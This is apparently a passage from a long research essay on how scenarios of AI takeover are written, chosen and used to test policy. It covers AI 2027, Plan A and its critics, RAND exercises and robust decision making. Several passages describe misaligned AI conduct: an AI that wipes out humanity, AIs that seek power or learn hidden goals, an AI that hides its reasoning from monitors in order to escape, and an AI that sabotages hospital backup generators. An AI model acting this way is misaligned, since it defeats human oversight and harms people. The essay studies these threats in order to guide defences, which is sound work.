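Experts make these errors too. The people who committed the conjunction fallacy in Istanbul were professional forecasters, and those whose probabilities added up to 164% were expert physicians. The mechanics in the fault tree experiment had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues judged them almost as insensitive as ordinary people to the branches missing from the tree.

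The mechanics did better than students who saw the same diagram. They moved about 41% of the missing branches' share to "other", compared with 16% for the students. Only 29 mechanics took part, so the exact difference means little. But a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject were more accurate and less biased when branches were missing, though they still didn't adjust enough.

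None of these experiments were about AI. Mechanics know from experience which faults are common, but specialists in AI takeover may know dozens of routes from years of reading and arguing about them without knowing how often each one happens.

So specialists may be less likely than the public to forget other routes when they read a story about one. But support theory suggests that they are also more likely to give takeover a high total probability, because they have unpacked it into so many routes. Someone who has spent as long studying how institutions survive crises would have unpacked the ways takeover could be avoided, and might give a low total.

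## Can one detailed scenario improve a plan?

A detailed scenario can show people that their plan for preventing an AI takeover won't work, even if the scenario misleads them about how likely a takeover is. Someone who proposes a treaty can write out how governments would negotiate it, sign it and try to cheat, and may reach a step that nobody knows how to carry out. The AI Futures Project calls this *scenario scrutiny*. Its results depend on how well the writers can judge what would happen next, and the project's earlier scenario, AI 2027, gives some evidence of how well they can.

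### How AI 2027 has held up

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how AI would develop over the following years. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

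In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027. It must then decide whether to keep using an AI that may be misaligned while a Chinese rival is close behind. In the "race" ending, it keeps using the AI, which eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, which was written second, the company puts more effort into alignment. People survive, but power becomes concentrated among those who control the AI, as Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, points out.

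Kokotajlo had written a shorter scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021. More than a year before ChatGPT came out, he predicted AIs that reason step by step, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. He also got many things wrong, and has said he overestimated the effects of AI-powered persuasion. Even so, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a reader who missed the date could have taken the 2021 scenario for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years.

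In February 2026 the authors of AI 2027 graded their predictions for 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of the story was taking about a year and a half. Individual predictions missed in both directions:

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| An AI scores 85% on a test of software engineering by the middle of the year | The best score was 74.5% |
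| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI was worth that by October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The best American companies were within about 2 months of each other |

Most of the predictions that couldn't be measured this way were on schedule. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had expected slower progress than *AI 2027* predicted, but its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) found an unnerving number of parallels between the story and real events by April. In the story, training an AI to code also makes it good at hacking. Anthropic reported the same cause when its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious security flaws, and it restricted access to the model to about 40 organisations. China, which has a major part in the story, had done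 much less than *AI 2027* predicted.

By November, AI 2027 no longer looked too fast. Starting from METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's research had sped up, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. On this measure, progress was five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had implied less than a 4% chance of this. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had also underestimated AI over the previous 18 months, and that superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) had underestimated it the most.

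AI 2027 can be wrong in places and still get many steps right, and it deserves credit for those. But nearly all the steps we can check so far concern AI capabilities and revenue. Nobody has yet faced OpenBrain's choice. Inference Magazine found the politics of that part "extremely unrealistic" because the American leaders in the story are jubilant about a decisive advantage over China, when real ones would worry that it might start a war. A plan that depends on governments needs AI 2027 to be right about how leaders would react, and it has much less of a record on that.

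### Writing the plan as a story

The AI Futures Project set out its method in October 2025. The writer takes a proposal, describes a plausible future in which the proposal makes the world better, and keeps asking what happens next. The writer also asks whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that no actor could do better by changing only its own actions. If a country in the story would gain by breaking a treaty, the writer must let that happen or explain what stops it.

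In the project's best example, writing a scenario exposed a gap in its own plan. Its writers wanted the United States and China to pause AI development before either had an AI that could outdo the best human programmers. When they reached the pause in the story, they realised that neither country could rely on the agreement without a way to check what the other was doing, and much of the technology for this didn't exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it, and changed their real priorities too. A story has dates, which makes this kind of gap easier to see. A list of recommendations could have included both a pause and research on verification without anyone noticing that the research has to finish first.

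Some proposals are less developed than they seem. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational" development of AI may not have thought about what that would look like in practice. People who want to beat China to AGI often don't say what America would do next. If it had a one-year lead, would it sabotage China's projects, sell China access, or just enjoy the economic growth until China caught up?

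Other proposals use a remedy that worked for a different problem. Retraining helped workers replaced by earlier machines because those machines couldn't do the new jobs. Someone who writes a scenario in which AI can do all office work has to say which jobs people move to, and how long it takes the AI to develop robots that can do those jobs too.

A proposal can also miss the main danger. A law that makes AI companies pay for any harm they cause would not spare OpenBrain the choice between using an AI it doesn't trust and losing its lead to a rival two months behind. The AI Futures Project accepts that such a law might still help against misuse, or make a small difference as part of a larger plan. In that case, it suggests looking for a future in which the law matters and asking how much the scenario had to change to get there.

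One reader objected that some governments act on ego or whim, so nobody should assume they will follow their incentives. Under the project's rules, governments can act this way, but the writer should give the reason whenever an actor passes up an obvious gain. This is sensible, but a writer can always find a reason, and only someone who knows the government in question can judge whether it's a good one.

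### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes what its authors think governments should do and predicts what would follow if they did. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains the main steps. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because very few companies can make them. They track down an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect, using technology that was one to two years from being ready. Companies keep training better AIs until they match the greatest human experts, then pause in the mid-2030s while the AIs work on alignment under heavy guard.

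These details constrain each other. The authors assume that China will hide the remaining 1.5% of its chips and use them to build a dangerous AI in secret, which they calculate would take more than a decade, so the pause can't last indefinitely. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* reports that the scenario's writers often had an idea they liked, then found that it contradicted another part of the story and had to choose between them.

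They did exempt one actor from their own rule. In the story, America makes only good decisions, while every other country acts in its own interests, including by trying to cheat. It's fair to assume that America accepts the plan, because the plan is a recommendation to America. But the plan also depends on a series of presidents making good decisions for more than a decade, and the story can't show whether they would, because their good decisions are one of its assumptions.

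### What the critics found

In Plan A, America keeps its data centres in Mongolia and China keeps its in Canada, so that each country can destroy the other's. If either breaks the deal, the other is supposed to do so, and this threat is meant to deter both from cheating.

Tom Davidson explains in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* why this threat matters so much. The deal holds back improvements in software but lets the number of chips grow. By 2033 the world has about 100 times as much computing power as in 2030, and by 2040 about 10,000 times as much. The project estimates that every tenfold increase would make an uncontrolled burst of AI self-improvement about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the burst would therefore be about 25 times (5²) faster than if nobody had ever made a deal. If it collapsed in 2040, the burst would be roughly 600 times (5⁴) faster.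 Progress that would have taken a year without a deal would take about two weeks after a collapse in 2033 and less than a day after one in 2040.

Davidson doubts that either country would carry out the threat. If America cheated, China could destroy America's data centres and lose its own to retaliation, or keep its own and join the race. Attacking would certainly do enormous economic damage, and might not even help China win, since America could already have copied its best AI to somewhere safe. Fear of retaliation, which stops each side from attacking in a nuclear standoff, could here stop a country from punishing the other for cheating.

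How much this matters depends on how likely a takeover is without a deal. If a takeover is almost certain anyway, a faster one is hardly worse, but a deal that breaks down could substantially raise a risk of only 10%. Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A overall but leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly.

Davidson's criticism is also good evidence for writing plans out in detail. He could calculate how much faster the burst would be because the plan gave the number of chips for each year. Nobody could have done that with a call for international cooperation. The authors already knew about the problem, partly because he had raised it after reading a draft. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) proposes writing a version that limits chips instead.

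At another point, Plan A seems not to work through what happens next. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that it gives the two countries no procedure for settling a disagreement before they start destroying each other's computers, and asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". One of Plan A's authors replied in the discussion of that piece that they had debated how much structure to include, and that countries that could see each other's research would be better off even if they had to muddle through. That may be true, but disagreements between rivals are among the most predictable events in the scenario.

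Readers also had trouble telling the recommendations from the plot. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* discusses a complaint by Richard Ngo, who had helped to improve the scenario. Ngo called it an optimistic forecast, and said it was hard to know which parts to aim for and which the authors had included for realism. For example, people in the scenario hand some control of government to AIs in 2040, and the AIs start building superintelligence soon afterwards. Ngo would prefer a slower handover, and according to Mowshowitz, so would the authors. Astral Codex Ten says the rush to superintelligence is there only for "narrative flow", and that the AIs should take until 2100 if they need to. A policymaker who read only the story could easily conclude that it recommends moving quickly.

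Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, objects to the scenario format itself. He argues that a scenario fixes its assumptions at the start, that it is easy to write one that favours a chosen outcome, and that the detail makes it seem more coherent than it is. The authors reply that it is very hard to write a *coherent* scenario that favours a chosen outcome, because its parts keep conflicting with each other. But a consistent scenario can still start from a false assumption. If Krier is right that AI will change the economy much more slowly than the authors expect, checking the scenario for consistency won't reveal the mistake.

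He also thinks governments do better with strategies that leave their options open. The authors reply that Plan A would give people ten extra years for trial and error. Still, scenario scrutiny probably makes flexible plans look worse than they are. A plan to watch closely and respond to problems as they arise seems to have little content until the scenario's writer decides how well people respond, and that decision largely determines how the scenario ends.

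### Exercises with many players

Letting other people make the choices in a scenario keeps its author from deciding everything. In each of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, for example, participants face a single imagined crisis and discuss what the U.S. president should do.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". In the scenario, American spies report that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for help.

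Participants faced the same events but recommended very different responses. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Their recommendations also depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to build AGI would keep a lasting advantage, and on how long they thought the government had to act. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess these questions quickly and to have a framework for working with AI companies.

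A second *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, April 2026) covers a scenario called "Viral Uplift", which RAND ran ten times with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-designed virus, causing a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. Participants disagreed about whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or transforms them, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better surveillance and early warning of disease.

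The exercises are most useful for showing which beliefs lead people to different plans. Participants all faced the same scenario, so different events can't explain why one wanted a race and another wanted an understanding with China. A government could start gathering evidence on the beliefs behind such disagreements before any crisis. The recommendations are weaker evidence about what to do. People who have just spent a session on a pandemic are likely to ask for disease surveillance, and running the same scenario ten times only collects more opinions about one possible future.

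### What a pass or a failure is worth

One plausible scenario in which a plan fails is enough to refute the claim that it will work however AI develops. Few people claim that much, so why the plan fails usually matters more than the fact that it does. Failure in a scenario with a 1% chance of happening lowers the plan's chance of success, by itself, by at most one percentage point. But if the plan fails there because nobody can verify a pause, it will probably also fail in most futures where the countries involved don't trust each other.

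By the same arithmetic, a plan's success in a scenario with a 1% chance of happening shows only that the plan works in that 1%. The plan's supporters have also usually chosen the scenario. The AI Futures Project accepts that passing the test isn't enough, and compares the test to asking a building firm for blueprints and structural calculations. Submitting them doesn't guarantee the firm the contract, but the client can use them to reject a firm whose building would fall down.

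The project lists several drawbacks of scenarios. They take a long time to read, and readers may get stuck on details that don't matter. They also don't show which parts the writers are sure of and which they guessed, since nobody wants to read a story in which the government takes over the AI companies "with 38% probability". The project describes anchoring as the biggest danger, meaning that writers rely too much on the one future they have written down. The simulation heuristic makes this worse. The project recommends writing many scenarios and choosing policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds.

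Lifland and colleagues soon had a reason to follow this advice. In Plan A, the two countries make their deal in 2029. Four months after publishing it, Lifland and colleagues expected that sometime in 2027 a company would be better off with only AIs as researchers than with only the best humans. If they are right, a deal in 2029 could come too late, and even the technology for checking it might not be ready in time. They now want the whole industry to pause first and an international agreement to follow. They had already said they wanted something like Plan A soon because they didn't know how much time was left, but the version they had worked out in most detail was for a world with more time.

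Writing many scenarios also takes a long time. The AI Futures Project spent most of a year on Plan A, though it says that even a one-page scenario is better than nothing. Larsen notes that nobody has publicly worked out a rival plan in nearly as much detail, and wants people to do this for an indefinite halt, limits on the number of chips, and a single international AI project. Until they do, it will be hard to compare Plan A fairly with its rivals, because critics can find flaws much more easily in a detailed plan.

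### Do tested plans turn out better?

Nobody seems to have shown that detailed scenarios improve plans. The AI Futures Project defends scenario scrutiny with arguments and analogies, such as generals who plan an invasion in detail even though they know the battle will go differently. It doesn't compare the results of plans that went through the process with those that didn't. No government has tried Plan A. The record of AI 2027 is evidence of skill at forecasting AI progress, which is different from skill at designing a treaty. The RAND reports describe what participants recommended but don't follow what happened to any policy afterwards.

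The best evidence is still the case of the missing verification technology, in which writing a story changed a real plan. Even there, someone might have found the gap without a story, by asking how each country would know that the other had stopped. Researchers could test whether scenarios help by giving the same AI policy proposals to two groups. One group would write scenarios, and the other would spend the same number of hours criticising the proposals in the ordinary way. Outside experts would then judge which group found more of the serious flaws.

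## How should a route be chosen, and how many are enough?

The AI Futures Project took most of a year to work out Plan A. A team that wants to study AI takeover in that much detail can manage only one or two scenarios, so it matters which ones it picks. People choose routes on at least six grounds, and the best ground depends on the job:

| Ground for choosing a route | Jobs it suits | Main weakness |
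|---|---|---|
| Most likely | Estimating risk; testing plans | Others may already be preparing for it |
| Worst | Finding defences | The deadliest route may be easy to stop |
| Soonest | Testing plans | Slow dangers drop out |
| Easiest to analyse | Showing that takeover is possible; making the danger imaginable | Easy routes may be unusual ones |
| Most neglected | Finding defences | People may have neglected it for a good reason |
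| Most informative about other routes | Finding defences; estimating risk | The team has to know something about the other routes first |

Yudkowsky and Soares chose the Sable story partly because it was easy to write. That is a good reason if the aim is to show that takeover is possible, because one workable route is enough and critics can check a simple one more thoroughly. But being easy to describe doesn't make a route more likely, so this reason wouldn't justify the choice if the aim were to estimate risk.

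The "worst" route to study could be the deadliest or the hardest to stop. Releasing greenhouse gases, as in RAND's study, is among the deadliest routes, but inspectors might well notice an AI making the gases. A team looking for a bounding case needs a route that is hard to stop, even if it kills fewer people.

Any ranking by severity also depends on what counts as harm. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated how badly various AI risks could turn out between 2025 and 2030, and put dangerous capabilities, competition and weapons at the top. They rated harm in ten areas, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. Loss of human control isn't one of the ten, so a takeover in which nobody died would count mainly as damage to rights and democracy.

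The route that could lead to takeover soonest is a good choice for testing plans, because a plan for next year has to work more or less as it stands. People can still improve a plan for 2040 when 2030 comes.

Neglected routes are good places to look for defences, because nobody has found the easy defences there yet. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, 2026) compares AI companies' safety and compliance frameworks to find which risks they prioritise, and calls the rest "orphan risks".

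A route can also be worth studying because studying it helps us understand others. For example, good evidence about whether an AI would be willing to push humanity aside would change the estimated likelihood of nearly all takeover routes.

### What is a study worth?

Scenarios can be compared by the value of studying each one, which is roughly its probability multiplied by the share of its harm that the study would help avert.

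Suppose an unprevented catastrophe counts as 100 points of harm. If a scenario has a 5% chance of happening and studying it would halve the harm, the study is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × 100, or 2.5 points. Studying a scenario with a 40% chance of happening is worth nothing if it wouldn't reduce the harm, perhaps because no defence would work or because other people have already built the defences.

Nobody knows these numbers for AI takeover, but the rule can hold even when the estimates are far off. If the chance of the first scenario is really 0.5%, studying it is worth 0.25 percentage points, which is still more than zero.

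When a study's lessons carry over to other scenarios, the rule should count those effects too. Suppose the study of the 5% scenario also leads to a safeguard that averts a tenth of the harm in the 40% scenario. That adds 4 points, for a total of 6.5, and most of the value now comes from a scenario the team never studied. Lessons can also do harm elsewhere. If the team advises keeping AI models secret, and secrecy makes a coup scenario with a 30% chance a tenth more harmful, the team should subtract 3 points. Without the 4 points from the 40% scenario, the study would then have done more harm than good.

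### Fifteen million futures

A team has to choose which routes to study because it cannot cover every possibility. Convergence Analysis explains why in a review of scenario planning, the practice of comparing strategies across several plausible futures instead of one forecast.

Planners usually build scenarios from a few uncertain features of the world. The economist Anton Korinek considered three possibilities for when AGI might arrive: in about 5 years, in about 20, or not in the foreseeable future. Anthropic considered three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. Combining the two gives nine scenarios, few enough to think through one by one.

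The number of possible combinations grows quickly as features are added. Hua and Belfield, who studied how well the EU could enforce its competition law as AI develops, used four features with three values each and one with six, which gives 3⁴ × 6, or 486 combinations. They mostly avoided the problem by considering each feature separately, but this can hide how features interact. For example, someone might prefer AGI to arrive in 20 years rather than 5, and prefer alignment to be easy rather than hard. But if alignment is easy, they might want AGI sooner for its benefits.

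Kilian and colleagues used 14 features, ten with three possible values and four with four. That gives 3¹⁰ × 4⁴, or 15,116,544 combinations. Reviewing them all at one minute each would take almost 29 years without a break. Each combination describes only the circumstances, and an AI might still take any of several routes in them.

Kilian's team reduced the millions of combinations to four scenarios. In 2022 they surveyed experts and other people interested in AI risk, asking them to rate how likely each value was and how much impact it would have. They averaged the answers, then paired up the values and gave each pair the average of its two values' scores. After they removed redundant or inconsistent pairs, 1,120 pairs remained. A clustering program sorted pairs with similar scores into four groups, and the team wrote a scenario for each.

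In "Balancing Act", AI progresses slowly as countries turn inward. In "Accelerating Change", technology moves faster than institutions can adapt. In "Shadow Intelligent Networks", many limited AIs together become hard to control. In "Emergence", the scenario closest to Sable, AI improves suddenly in one place and seeks power. "Emergence" ranked as the least likely of the four and the most harmful.

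The four scenarios depend on forecasts at every step, so Convergence Analysis warns that they are only as accurate as the forecasters. The forecasters may have been badly wrong about timing. They thought advanced AI was much more likely to arrive in 20 to 40 years than in under 20, so every scenario except "Emergence" has it arriving after about 2042. The AI Futures Project has more recently forecast that it will arrive well before then.

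Better forecasters might not solve this. A large survey of AI researchers found that their answers changed with the wording of the questions, and concluded that even the averages weren't an accurate guide. The Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts and superforecasters debate the risk of extinction for months, and the two groups still didn't agree.

The averaged likelihood scores also reflect how plausible the parts of a scenario seemed to respondents, rather than how likely those parts are to occur together. Respondents gave AGI a score of 51 out of 100 and a competitive race towards it 55, so the pair scored 53. If these scores were probabilities, the chance of both happening could be at most 51%, and it would be 28% if the two were independent.

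### Sets of five scenarios

Governments and think tanks now publish small sets of scenarios to help officials plan. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) considers six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure and controllable it is, how widely people use it, how many jobs it replaces, and how well countries cooperate. Its five scenarios range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work from 2029.

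For its previous set of scenarios, developed in 2023, the office considered two extremes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. Its staff removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent and kept 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

The office gives no probabilities for its scenarios. It leaves out any response by the British government so that officials can test their own policies against each one. Take-Off is the only scenario in which AIs have learned hidden goals and gained significant control over critical systems. A department that considers Take-Off far-fetched might therefore dismiss the whole problem of controlling AI, even though the office warns that AIs operating outside human control could do significant harm without any dramatic improvement in their abilities.

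*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, also has five scenarios: Plateau, Big AI (a few companies dominate), Arms Race, Diplomacy and Takeoff. Each has two endings, and in one of the ten endings, "Loss of Control", AIs try to consolidate power.

CFG started with 25 features and kept the nine that seemed most independent of each other. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. Its researchers then discarded the combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised the stories with help from 20 outside experts.

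Discarding one pair of answers can remove many combinations. CFG set aside futures in which nobody can reliably align very capable AI but AI never speeds up AI research by a factor of three. Its reason was that AI would be less capable in such futures, so misalignment would matter less. That pair of answers appears in 128 of the 512 combinations. Christiano's story about measurement, in which AI improves gradually, might be among them.

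CFG also left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers, not because it considered these futures unlikely. That is a sensible way to choose scenarios for planning, but counting scenarios chosen this way doesn't measure risk, so one ending in ten about loss of control doesn't imply a 10% chance of it.

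For CFG's later report, *AI Preparedness*, evaluators used the five scenarios to compare more than 40 policy options for Europe. They judged how urgent and politically feasible each was, how hard it would be to carry out, and how well it would perform in each scenario. CFG kept 20, including hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure against hackers, and developing technology to verify international agreements. It also flagged options as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw a serious drawback in a particular scenario.

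Most of these options are meant to strengthen Europe's position in general, not to prevent a takeover. CFG also says it preferred options that work across scenarios to highly specific ones. Under the value rule, that preference can be a mistake. For example, a measure that halves the harm in one scenario with a 10% chance is worth 5 points even if it is useless in the other four, while a measure that averts 3% of the harm in every scenario is worth at most 3 points.

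### Starting from the plan

All of these groups wrote their scenarios first and then tested policies on them. Researchers at RAND, including Robert Lempert, developed *robust decision making*, a method that instead starts with a plan and searches for the conditions in which the plan fails.

The analysts build a computer model of how the plan would work out and decide what would count as failure. They run the model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions. Then they look for a simple description that fits most of the failures and few of the successes, and use it as the scenario. Benjamin Bryant and Lempert called this step *scenario discovery* in 2010. Finally, they look for a change to the plan that would help under those conditions, and test the revised plan in the same way.

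Lempert and David Groves used this method for a water agency in Southern California. They found that the agency's plan would do badly if three things happened together: much less rain fell, the supply of imported water shrank more than expected, and less rain soaked into the aquifers. The agency could then watch for those conditions without having to predict the climate.

Suppose a government plans to order a company to shut down its AI if monitors catch the AI trying to escape. Analysts simulate 1,000 futures, and the plan fails in 200. In most of the failures, the AI can hide its reasoning from the monitors and the government takes more than a month to act. Both conditions hold in 180 of the 1,000 futures, and the plan fails in 160 of those. The two conditions together therefore account for 80% of the failures, and the plan fails in 89% of the futures where both hold.

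Suppose the government is considering letting an official order a shutdown within hours. This would lower the chance of catastrophe by 30 percentage points when both conditions hold, but it would also take staff away from other safety work, raising the chance of catastrophe by 1 point in every future. The change is worth making if the chance that both conditions hold is above about 3% (1 in 30). Officials could agree on the change even if some put that chance at 10% and others at 50%, since both figures are above 3%.

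This is a good way to choose a route for testing a plan, because it finds the routes that matter to that plan rather than the ones that make good stories. It depends on having a good model, though, because a computer can find only the failures that its model allows. Engineers understand roughly how rain refills an aquifer, but nobody has a trustworthy model of an AI trying to outwit a government. A team without a model can still start from its plan and ask what would have to be true for the plan to fail, which is close to scenario scrutiny.

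### What the EU expects of AI companies

Developers of the most advanced AI models can comply with part of the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the rules on the most serious risks, including loss of control. Its drafters expected them to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

A company that signs the code agrees to identify the serious risks from its model and write scenarios for each one. It then uses the scenarios to model each risk and estimate its probability and severity, in words or in numbers. Finally, it decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for mistakes in the assessment.

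The code requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be "appropriate". A fixed number would make little sense, because one risk may have many more routes than another. But a company could write two or three scenarios that its safeguards happen to handle and conclude that the risk is low.

Other parts of the code make this harder. Companies agree to run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and to give independent evaluators access to their models after release. They also normally sort risks into levels by what a model can do, so a company may have to add safeguards when its model becomes able to hack well, even if none of its scenarios describes what the model would hack.

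### Defences that don't depend on the route

Some defences require much less guessing about routes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for a broad set of defences that includes alignment as only one part. They call resilience, the ability to withstand a shock and recover from it, "the most neglected component today". A hospital that can run for a week without its computer network is safer whether a criminal, an escaped AI or a flood takes the network down.

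Such a measure can score well under the value rule even if it helps only a little each time. If the catastrophes it helps with have a combined probability of 60%, and it averts 5% of the harm in each, it is worth 3 points. Halving the harm in a single scenario with a 5% chance is worth 2.5 points.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention, such as testing a model before release, and contain little about how everyone would respond together if prevention failed. The proposed explanation is that the benefits of a good response are spread across society, while the costs fall on whoever prepares for it, so each company has a reason to do too little. Mengesha suggests borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, where organisations agree in advance on what they will do and coordinate through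 standing bodies.

The main objection is that general resilience may not stop a capable adversary. Unlike a flood, an AI could deliberately sabotage a hospital's backup generator first, or attack every hospital at once. In the Sable story, the plague's survivors help complete the takeover by handing their GPUs to Sable as part of their effort to recover.

Recovery is also impossible after a takeover, because a takeover is lasting by definition. Resilience can help only before a takeover, by making an attack fail or giving people more time to respond. Buterin's air filters and secure software are defences of this type.

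Kapoor and colleagues' answer depends on their forecast that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They say many AI company leaders instead believe that superintelligence will remove such limits. Narayanan and Kapoor had gone further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), describing AI as a tool that people can keep control of. They argued that if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse, for example by increasing inequality.

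Either forecast would be dangerous to rely on if it were wrong. Resilience alone, for example, could be far too little if a superintelligence did attack. There is a strong case for building some resilience under either forecast, but the case for relying on it is only as strong as the prediction that no AI will be able to defeat it.

### One deep scenario or several shallow ones

A team that spreads its time over several scenarios is less likely to prepare for the wrong future. Suppose it has three months to divide between two scenarios that would do equal harm, one with a 10% chance of happening and the other with a 6% chance. The first month spent on either averts 20% of that scenario's harm, the second another 10%, and the third another 5%. Spending all three months on the likelier scenario averts, on average, 3.5% of the harm either scenario would cause. Spending two months on that one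 and one month on the other averts 4.2%.

That calculation assumes the first month is the most useful, which isn't always true. The AI Futures Project found the gap in its own plan only after following the story as far as the pause. If the first two months had produced nothing and the third had averted 40% of the harm, staying with the more likely scenario would have been worth 4 points, and splitting the time would have been worth nothing.

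Short scenarios also tend to lose the connections between events. CFG acknowledges that it lost some variations when it grouped its combinations into stories, and that it left out most effects on particular industries to keep the set readable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* covers six kinds of catastrophe but gives each only a simple chain of steps. Its chain for gradual loss of control leaves out corporate lobbying, so it is hard to see why governments wouldn't step in.

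Finally, critics have less to examine in a short scenario. Sceptics of detailed scenarios object that a series of plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). A shorter story has fewer steps that can go wrong, but partly because it omits them. If a one-page scenario includes only the line "governments agree to a pause", nobody can point out that the inspectors' equipment won't be ready in time.
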